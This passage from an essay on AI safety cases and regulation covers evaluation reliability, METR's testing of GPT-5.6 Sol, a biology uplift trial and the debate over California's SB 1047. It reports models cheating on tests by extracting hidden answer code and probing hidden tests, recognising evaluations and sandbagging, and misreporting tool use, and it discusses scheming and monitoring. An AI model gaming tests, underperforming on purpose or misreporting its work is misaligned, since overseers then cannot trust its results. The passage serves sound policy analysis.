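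A valid test measures what its users claim it measures. If a developer cites a biology quiz to show that a model can't help anyone make a weapon, there should be evidence that quiz scores track how much help the model can really give. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a 2026 paper on predicting performance, uses a high jumper to explain the aim. An athlete's 85 per cent success rate across all attempts is little help in predicting the next jump, but if we know the athlete can clear two metres and no more, we can predict failure at three. An evaluator who could measure a model's abilities in this way could predict how it would do on untested tasks.

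Error rates measure how often a test passes a dangerous model and how often it flags a harmless one. Apollo Research hoped that evaluators could one day state, for example, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. Evaluators would also have to know how much of the range of possible inputs their test had covered, since a test with a single prompt covers almost none of it.

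Results are reproducible if a second team running the same test on the same model gets the same answer, and if trivial changes to the test's wording do not alter that answer.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. Inability arguments depend heavily on it because they need an upper bound on what the model can do. Average performance under ordinary prompts is of little use if a determined user can get much more out of the model. Apollo Research suggested measuring how much computation the best available methods need to elicit a behaviour for the first time, which would at least give developers a measure of how hard a capability is to elicit.

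### The diagnosis in 2024

The evaluations of early 2024 did badly by these standards, and Apollo Research called current practice "much more an art than a science". It cited evidence that subtle changes to a prompt's format could change the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift a score by about 5 points. Offering a model a large imaginary tip also improved its answers.

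Upper bounds were just as unreliable. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it used a new prompting method to report a record score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 did better when each model answered 32 times and the most common answer counted. Days later, Microsoft took the record with another technique. If prompting alone could change the ranking of the leading models, a low score on a dangerous-capability test might also reflect the prompt. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions for certain tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

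Evaluators had tests for dangerous capabilities by then. Buhl and colleagues point to those of Phuong and colleagues (2024), whose work they also cite as an example of forecasting, which a developer might use to justify its capability thresholds. Although Buhl and colleagues had doubts about the methods, they thought it plausible that such tests were adequate for the systems of the time. Even a crude test may be enough to show that a model is below a red line if the model is far below it.

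Some of the missing science already existed in other fields. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, supported Apollo Research's message but raised the problem of duplicating their work. These fields have long experience of working out whether a test measures what it should, so part of the task was to borrow their methods.

### Where the tests stand in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that current methods still do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after, for instance because a model can find the right option by a shortcut. Good scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Models that developers had tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although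 their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Nor can testers anticipate every failure. For example, some safeguards failed when users put a harmful request in the past tense.

The report also found that reliable testing had become harder since the previous edition in January 2025, because models more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

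#### A measurement that depends on how one scores cheating

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually summarises a model's ability at software work as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

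METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement of what the model could do.

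More runs would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't show whether a model that steals the answer could have done the work. How to score a stolen answer depends on the danger being assessed. It should probably not count as a success when the question is whether the model can carry out long research projects. But if the concern is that the model might evade controls, finding the hidden code is itself evidence of a relevant ability.

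Even so, METR did not think the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the most serious self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A safety case could reasonably make the same argument, but the reader would need to know that the main test contributed little. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had been able to cite a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, as part of a finding of low risk. The longest tasks were already weakly calibrated before GPT-5.6 Sol. In January 2026, METR had measured how long people took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

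METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that telling concealment from improvement takes deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. A developer's safety case could therefore not rely on a falling rate of misbehaviour alone.

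#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to reason about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in an experimental OpenAI training run. A developer might therefore make its own tests less informative through training meant for another purpose.

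*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), measured how easily models can recognise tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the same model's work and judged whether each came from an evaluation. They classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every type of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. Obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py", largely explained the result. In the two groups of alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62 to 76 per cent of samples, compared with 0.12 per cent in ordinary use.

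An inability argument could be wrong if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. But a model that recognises a test may still try its hardest, so high rates of recognition do not show how often sandbagging happens in practice.

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making the test look like real use. They took conversations that people had had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They studied GPT-5.4 and earlier models in the same series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was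 too low by a factor of 21. They had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the actual rate was 35.2.

This is real progress, since developers can now make some predictions before release and later check how wrong they were. The results for GPT-5.4 are also a warning. The researchers expected their method to beat the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, but overall they found no support for this. The method did better for behaviours whose frequency changed considerably.

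Simulating conversations measures common misbehaviour, whereas safety cases are mainly concerned with rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 per cent. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, but old conversations may not reveal a danger that comes from a new capability.

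#### A biology test with people in it

Benchmarks can also overstate danger. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, raising fears that they could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

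Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 (6.6 per cent) without it. But participants with AI got further through most of the procedures, and more of them grew cells successfully. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

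The trial's success rates of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent would not support a developer's claim that its model gives beginners no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, particularly for newer models or models connected to better tools.

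Still, the trial is useful to a regulator because, unlike a quiz, it measures how much models help actual people, in conditions closer to the feared event. It shows that expert-level answers did not make beginners competent virologists that summer. A safety case could cite the trial, along with the range of its estimate, as evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave modest help to untrained people. The trial provides little evidence about skilled users or models released a year later.

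### What a passed test is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much reassurance a test can provide. Suppose that before testing a new model, a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a dangerous capability. The test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models. Let *p* be the starting probability, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is:

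*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, and that the test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Then 30 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones pass, so about 3.4 per cent of the 885 models that pass are dangerous.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
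|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 7.6 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 68 per cent |

Immature tests can give a regulator good reason for concern well before they can offer much reassurance. A pass on the weakest test in the table lowers the estimate only from 10 to 7.6 per cent, while a failure raises it from 10 to 40 per cent. Even this test does not make the regulator's position worse, provided everyone knows how weak it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

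These percentages describe the chance that the model has the capability, while the yearly ceiling of 10^-7 in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues applies to the chance that a disaster happens, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose again that a model with the capability has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing the disaster. The yearly risk after a pass is then about 7.6 × 10^-5 with the weakest test, 3.4 × 10^-5 with the middle one and 5.8 × 10^-6 with the best, which is still 58 times the ceiling.

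To reach 10^-7 on these assumptions, the test would have to catch about 99.91 per cent of dangerous models, and someone would have to show that it does. If testers could collect dangerous models like laboratory samples, the test would need to catch around 3,500 in a row to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence on statistics alone. The exercise that Wasil and colleagues propose, in which a developer looks for deceptive models among perhaps 100, would be far too small. If 50 were deceptive and the developer found them all, the result would only rule out a miss rate above about 6 per cent.

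Combining tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, would together leave a risk of about 1.1 per cent after the model passed both. But if a model sandbags whenever a question looks like a test, a second test of that kind adds almost nothing. A developer who multiplies the error rates of several similar tests will therefore get a very small figure that is a poor guide to the actual risk.

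The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the regulator had started with a 50 per cent estimate of danger, even the best test in the table would leave a 5 per cent chance of danger after the model passed. Regulators will have reason to start with a higher estimate as models improve. In 2025, according to the report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons.

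Whether a test is good enough also depends on the risk ceiling. With the best test in the example, the imaginary model would meet Wasil and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, if that is a yearly figure. It would meet Clymer and colleagues' looser limit of 0.1 per cent, also taken per year, with no test at all, because a 10 per cent chance of danger times one in a thousand is 0.01 per cent. Evaluations that are too immature for one ceiling may therefore be adequate, or even unnecessary, for another. A legislature cannot know whether the science is ready until it has set a ceiling.

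### From weak tests to no mandate

The argument that evaluations are too immature for the law to require safety cases is weakest where the problem is random error. If a score varies with the wording of the test, testers can use many wordings and report the spread. If a sample is small, they can enlarge it or leave a wider safety margin. A law can require developers to do these things, or explain why they did not, without waiting for perfect tests. Precision can be slow and expensive, though. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and 153 people and was inconclusive, and two of the companies released new models before it ended. If a regulator required narrow uncertainty intervals for every dangerous task, the results would often arrive after people had stopped using the models tested.

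Systematic underestimation is more serious, because repeating the test makes a wrong answer look more certain. A developer that prompts its model badly a thousand times will get a precise estimate that is too low. Suppose a regulator believes that a test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models when it catches only 30 per cent. If a model passes, the regulator will put the risk that it is dangerous at 0.6 per cent when it should be 7.6 per cent, which is 13 times higher. The regulator's mistaken belief about the test produces the false assurance that people on the voluntary-first path fear.

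The developer can reduce part of this error by training the model to do the task, removing its safeguards, giving it better tools, or letting outsiders try. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version of the model without guardrails. Without such access, outside testers would find it harder to spot underperformance. A voluntary arrangement can provide this access, but the developer sets the terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Here, the weakness of evaluations is partly a reason for legal duties, since a law could guarantee testers access and the right to publish.

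People who favour a mandate can also reply that a proper safety case must state these weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues expect the developer to say how confident it is in each claim. On this view, a developer that presented the 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol without the other two estimates would have written a bad safety case, and a reviewer could reject it for that reason without knowing the model's true ability.

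The reply works well for known weaknesses but much less well for flaws that nobody has noticed, and developers have some reason not to look for flaws that would delay a release. Checking predictions against real use, as Williams and colleagues did, helps to expose both kinds when the failures are common. For rare catastrophes, the risk could be far above the ceiling even after years of use without one.

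Without a valid test, an inability argument lacks an essential step, and no statement of confidence can replace it. A legal mandate cannot create the missing evidence, so a developer that has to write something may use the nearest available benchmark instead. This is a strong objection to making regulatory approval depend on inability arguments. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers only to file a safety case, because a developer could write that it knows of no valid test for a particular danger. The regulator would then learn where the gaps are and which developers have released models despite them. If the law also required approval, the regulator would have to decide whether a developer that cannot show its system is safe may release it anyway, which depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

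## Who bears the burden when safety cannot be shown

A law requiring safety cases must specify what happens when a developer cannot write a convincing one. If the developer may release the system anyway, the public bears the risk until somebody shows that the system is dangerous. Requiring the developer to hold the system back until somebody shows that it is safe puts the burden of delay on the company and its customers.

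People who want the law to wait can point to still unsettled methods. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues found significant limitations in the AI alignment community's research on safety cases. Buhl and colleagues accept that a missing method may justify delay, but they don't think missing safeguards do. This distinction is probably the best reply to the call to wait.

Suppose a model can help build a weapon, and users can get around its refusals with cleverly worded prompts, as they easily did with the safeguards of 2024. An honest safety case for this model would fail today, and would still fail after twenty years of progress in writing safety cases, because the model itself is unsafe. A regulator who waits for better methods gains nothing here, and may allow the model's release in the meantime.

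The reply is much weaker for a harmless system, because its developer also fails if nobody knows how to show that the system is harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, a rule that no developer can satisfy keeps the 900 harmless models off the market along with the 100 dangerous ones.

### The objection that this is a ban

Critics say that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. They are right that if developers need approval before release, no system can be released until a developer can meet the standard. Legislators who believe they are voting for a paperwork requirement should know this. Whether the ban would be a mistake depends on how dangerous the systems are and what would be lost by delaying them.

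If a developer can't justify a general release, the only option Buhl and colleagues leave it is to argue for a narrower one. It could write a safety case for a single application and widen the case as the evidence improves, and it would have a commercial reason to do that work. Narrowing the release helps less against theft of the model or harm the system could do inside the company that built it.

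The objection also depends on how much certainty the law demands. California's legislators changed their answer several times in 2024.

### How SB 1047 changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* in the California Legislature in February 2024. By June it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It targeted harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

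An early version of California's SB 1047 required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". An April redline, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made this step optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer who claimed the exemption escaped many of the bill's other duties. Under the June text, a developer who did not claim it could still train a model, but had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, and refrain from training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer who could not show that a model was harmless could therefore still train it, provided they managed the risk.

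The June amendments also lowered the degree of certainty required. Until then, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Legislators replaced this with "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability and would not come close to having one, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A capability test can hardly ever exclude a possibility, but several good tests and a safety margin might give reasonable assurance. A California Assembly committee later proposed dropping the exemption, but "reasonable assurance" remained in the rules about safety protocols.

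In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it could not support the bill as it stood. Its main objection was that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit an industry with established best practices, but in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework, and had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that state agencies with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

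Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol but letting them choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to it.

This avoids asking officials to judge a safety argument before anyone knows how to write a good one, but it postpones the judgement until after a disaster, when the company may be unable to pay. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in lighter enforcement, though it argued that companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks without regulation.

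Wiener accepted much of this in August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also dropped a planned agency to oversee developers and gave its main tasks to an existing one.

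The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly independent audits from 2026. But it moved the burden away from the developer, who no longer had to supply assurance, as the June wording required, but had to act carefully. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would normally have had to persuade a court that the developer had not done so. A law that forbids release without evidence of safety blocks a model whose risk is unknown, but one that forbids release where the risk is unreasonable may not, because somebody first has to establish the risk.

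### Replies from supporters, and the veto

Critics of California's SB 1047 kept complaining that developers would have to prove their models safe, even after the bill had lost any wording that might have justified the complaint. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which researchers at Caltech called such proof virtually impossible. They were right about proof, but by then the bill asked for reasonable assurance and explicitly said that this did not mean certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped to get the standard removed, which made the bill less rigorous about safety and more legally certain. It considers the limit on lawsuits before harm occurs the most significant amendment, and a serious loss of protection. After the standard changed to reasonable care, the blogger thezvi replied, fairly, in *Guide to SB 1047*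 that nobody had to prove anything.

In a second letter that August, Anthropic argued that immature science counts against detailed rules, but also makes a law that pushes companies to invest in the science more useful. The amended bill pushed them by making the quality of a company's protocol relevant to its liability. Anthropic thought prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years. It still worried about binding requirements for auditors and about court orders before any harm had occurred. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were less satisfied, and told the Assembly's speaker that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems.

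Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved as dangerous. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that developers would be unable to comply, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences.

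His complaint about small models supports covering more models or choosing them differently, but not exempting the largest ones from a legal duty. His complaint about context is better, because a model that only sorts invoices needs less of a safety argument than one that answers anybody's questions. A safety case with a narrow scope would reflect this. But the developers that SB 1047 covered mostly sold general-purpose systems to the public, so users could often reach both harmless and harmful functions through the same chat window.

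Newsom also wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working on guardrails with leading researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. This was a version of the call to wait, and it left the public with the uncertainty about whether new models were safe, since developers could release them without the duties in SB 1047 while the experts gathered evidence. In a later analysis, California Assembly staff warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities suddenly leapt. thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found it hard to reconcile the governor's demand for safety protocols with his rejection of a bill whose main effect was to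 require them.

### Which standards an immature science can meet

"Safe enough" can mean at least three things, and whether a duty to show safety amounts to a ban depends a good deal on which meaning the legislature chooses.

An absolute standard sets a limit on risk, such as the 10^-7 a year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. It limits what the public cares about, the likelihood of a disaster. But a developer can't show that its model meets a strict limit without knowing how often its tests miss a danger. At present, it could do so only for a model so weak that hardly anyone would dispute that it met the limit. A looser limit would let more developers comply but would allow more risk.

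Under a comparative standard, a new system has to be at least as safe as something people already accept. This suits self-driving cars, because human drivers crash often enough to provide a baseline. The June text of SB 1047 contained a version of this standard, which let a developer claim the exemption if its model was no more capable in general than an exempt model, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Ordinary benchmarks can support such a claim reasonably well.

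At the frontier, however, the comparison often fails because a model more capable than any before it has no accepted equal. Comparing the world with and without the model is possible but difficult. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was an attempt at this, and its results were inconclusive. Repeated comparisons can also let risk build up. If reviewers accept ten models in succession, judging each to be about as safe as its predecessor when it carries 20 per cent more risk, the tenth carries about six times the original risk.

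A third approach requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Industries that use this standard usually define three bands. In the top band, the risk is unacceptable and the operator may not go ahead. In the middle band, it must adopt every reasonable safeguard. In the bottom band, it doesn't have to do anything more. A developer can meet the middle band's requirement without knowing exactly how large the risk is, as long as it knows which safeguards exist and roughly what they cost and achieve. While the science of evaluation is immature, developers can get this information more easily than a reliable estimate of the risk of a rare disaster.

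The weakness is at the boundary of the top band, because a developer who claims to be below it is making an absolute claim about risk. If the regulator drops that boundary, the developer of a very dangerous system could comply by adopting the few safeguards available, however poorly they work. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar structure. Its reasonable care requirement resembled the middle band, and its prohibition on unreasonable risk set an upper limit without specifying a number.

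### If nobody can write the case in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that companies will probably fail to meet a strict absolute standard if AI that could replace virtually all human cognitive work comes soon. His example of such a standard is keeping the risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, below 0.25 per cent over the life of the company. If a company builds this kind of AI within four years, he thinks it has a less than 20 per cent chance of producing a convincing case.

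Security is one obstacle to showing that a model is safe, because a thief who steals the model can remove its safeguards. The company would therefore have to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company could manage this in four years, at least without severely reducing its productivity.

The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which an AI system conceals aims that conflict with its developers'. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 15 per cent chance that all the evidence turns out favourably, and even then he would put the chance of scheming at around 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would require a further reduction of about twelvefold. Monitoring and restrictions might contain a scheming system, but he gives a 40 per cent chance that they could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a tolerable cost. Earlier AI systems could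 speed up the research, though most of the help would come from systems that needed safety cases themselves.

These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and he admits that estimates of scheming depend heavily on one's starting assumptions. He does not need precise numbers for his argument, because a company that failed on either security or scheming would have no adequate case.

Greenblatt also thinks it is much harder to produce a safety case that outsiders can audit than evidence that would convince an expert who studied it for a long time. Buhl and colleagues had doubted that a developer could have good reasons for confidence but be unable to write them down. If Greenblatt is right, requiring approval would hold back some systems that well-informed people had reason to trust. A regulator might still prefer that to relying on those people's private judgment, because the people who know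 a system best usually work for its developer.

Greenblatt does not expect companies to stop voluntarily when they cannot write a safety case. A company that stopped for years would lose its place at the frontier, and he thinks a relatively responsible company often should continue, because it can use its systems to reduce the risk from less careful rivals. A law that bound every major developer would weaken both reasons for continuing. He mostly sets such a law aside because he thinks governments are unlikely to act that forcefully in time.

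His argument therefore counts at least as heavily against the voluntary-first path as against a mandate, because it implies that developers will go ahead without an adequate case. It also confirms part of the objection that an approval duty is a ban, since with a ceiling as low as his, the duty could stop the most capable systems for many years. Anyone who proposes the duty should be ready to defend that result.

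In January 2026, Jan Wehner asked whether people who work on AI safety should prioritize safety cases. He emailed researchers and published two replies, one from Joshua Clymer, first author of the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, and one from an anonymous expert. He also included passages from published work, including Greenblatt's. The replies show where informed people disagree, though two are too few to represent the field.

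Clymer thought companies could already write comprehensive safety cases but publishing them was not worth the work. He believed OpenAI and Anthropic could give high assurance against the misuse of current models for chemical or biological weapons. He did not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. The anonymous expert was more doubtful about the method itself, because general-purpose systems have so many uses that developers would need many separate cases, and because it is hard to say how much confidence any of them deserves.

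They also differed on policy. The anonymous expert thought developers should have to argue that their systems are safe, because they want to deploy systems that may be unsafe. For the near term, Clymer preferred reports of observed risks, since safety cases take more work and restrict development more. Greenblatt also favoured risk reports, partly because he expected strong safety cases to be unachievable. Wehner himself would ideally require strong safety cases before deployment, but doubted that there was enough political support.

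Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different standards. Clymer thought that, with a couple of years of careful research, one could be more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system was safe, but he did not consider this enough. A 10 per cent doubt is forty times Greenblatt's ceiling of 0.25 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate safety case.

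### What each mistake would cost

The right standard also depends on the cost of getting the decision wrong. Suppose that releasing a model could cause a loss of $500 billion, and that blocking it would prevent the loss but cost $2 billion in delayed benefits. If *p* is the probability that release causes the loss, the regulator should block the model when *p* × $500 billion is more than $2 billion, or when *p* is above 0.4 per cent. If delay costs $20 billion instead, the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

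In the earlier example, a model that passed had a 7.6, 3.4 or 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, depending on which of the three tests it passed. A pessimistic assumption is that every dangerous model causes the loss once released.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Expected loss from releasing a model that passes | If delay costs $2 billion | If delay costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
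| 30 per cent | $38 billion | Block | Block |
| 70 per cent | $17 billion | Block | Release |
| 95 per cent | $3 billion | Block | Release |

The regulator should block the model even after it has passed the best test if delay is cheap, but passing the middle test is enough to justify release if delay is expensive. The regulator therefore needs some estimate of the stakes as well as a judgment of how good the tests are. The result also depends on how often dangerous models are assumed to cause the loss. If only one in ten did, the regulator should block the model in just one of the six situations, where it had passed only the weakest test and delay cost $2 billion.

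The size of the loss can also reverse the answer. SB 1047 counted some harms as critical once damage reached $500 million. If a disaster caused only that much loss, preventing it would not justify a delay costing $2 billion on financial grounds alone, even if the disaster were certain to happen without the delay.

In practice, the regulator doesn't know *p*. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 5 per cent, they fall on both sides of either threshold, and experts who disagree that widely are unlikely to agree on an average. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that party loses when the evidence is inconclusive. There is some reason to place the burden on the developer, since in this example the loss from a wrongful release is 250 times the loss from a wrongful delay when the loss from delay is low, and still 25 times when it is high.

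The thresholds also depend on the assumption that blocking removes the risk completely. If a rival releases a similar model, or the developer learns little during the delay, blocking might remove only half of the risk, and the thresholds would double to 0.8 and 8 per cent. But a delay that gives testers time to build a better test has a value that the calculation does not include.

A calculation for a single decision also misses the combined risk from a whole industry. If a regulator approved twenty models, each with an independent 0.4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 7.7 per cent. The calculation treats a dollar as the same whoever loses it, although the developer takes much of the profit from release and strangers suffer much of the harm. It cannot put a sensible dollar value on extinction, and anyone who thinks extinction possible will want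 a threshold much lower than 0.4 per cent.

Finally, the regulator would get much of its evidence about *p* from the developer's own safety case. A company that stands to lose billions from a delay has a strong reason to make *p* look small.

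## Safety cases written only to satisfy the rule

A developer can make its risk look small without lying, by running the tests it expects to pass, describing its safeguards at length, and giving the result to an official who has a week to read it. Compliance theatre means producing the required documents without the safety work or the doubt that they should record. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls this habit a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

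A rough way to spot a theatrical safety case is to ask whether anything its writers might have found could have changed the developer's plans. Theatre differs from fraud, in which someone knowingly makes a false claim to deceive the reader. Someone who writes a theatrical safety case may believe every sentence, having never looked for a reason not to. Theatre also differs from honest error. If a team searches hard for dangers and misses one, its safety case is wrong, but the search was real and may have turned up other problems. Dull paperwork isn't always theatre either. Recording which version of a model the testers used is tedious, but nobody can repeat the test without that record.

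### How a weak case becomes an official assurance

The process has four steps, and none of them needs bad faith:

1. The developer settles on a release date before anyone writes the safety case, so the authors already know what it has to conclude.
2. The authors gather evidence for that conclusion and give little attention to evidence against it.
3. The reviewer has less time, less data and less knowledge of the system than the authors, and so checks that the document is complete, not that it is right.
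4. The reviewer accepts the case, and managers, customers and other officials take the acceptance as proof that the system is safe.

The second step can badly mislead a regulator. In the earlier example, a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If the regulator starts with a 10 per cent estimate of danger, one pass lowers it to 3.4 per cent. Suppose the developer runs three independent tests of this quality and reports only one that the model passed. A regulator who does not know about the other two will still arrive at 3.4 per cent. But a dangerous model will pass at least one of the three about 66 per cent of the time, so the estimate should fall only to 6.8 per cent. With ten tests, it should fall only to 9.7 per cent.

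The authors need not hide the failures deliberately. After each one, an engineer can sincerely decide that something was wrong with the test.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

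The danger dated back to about 1969, when the manufacturers fitted the hot duct. They added to the duct in about 1979 and made a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, to identify and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

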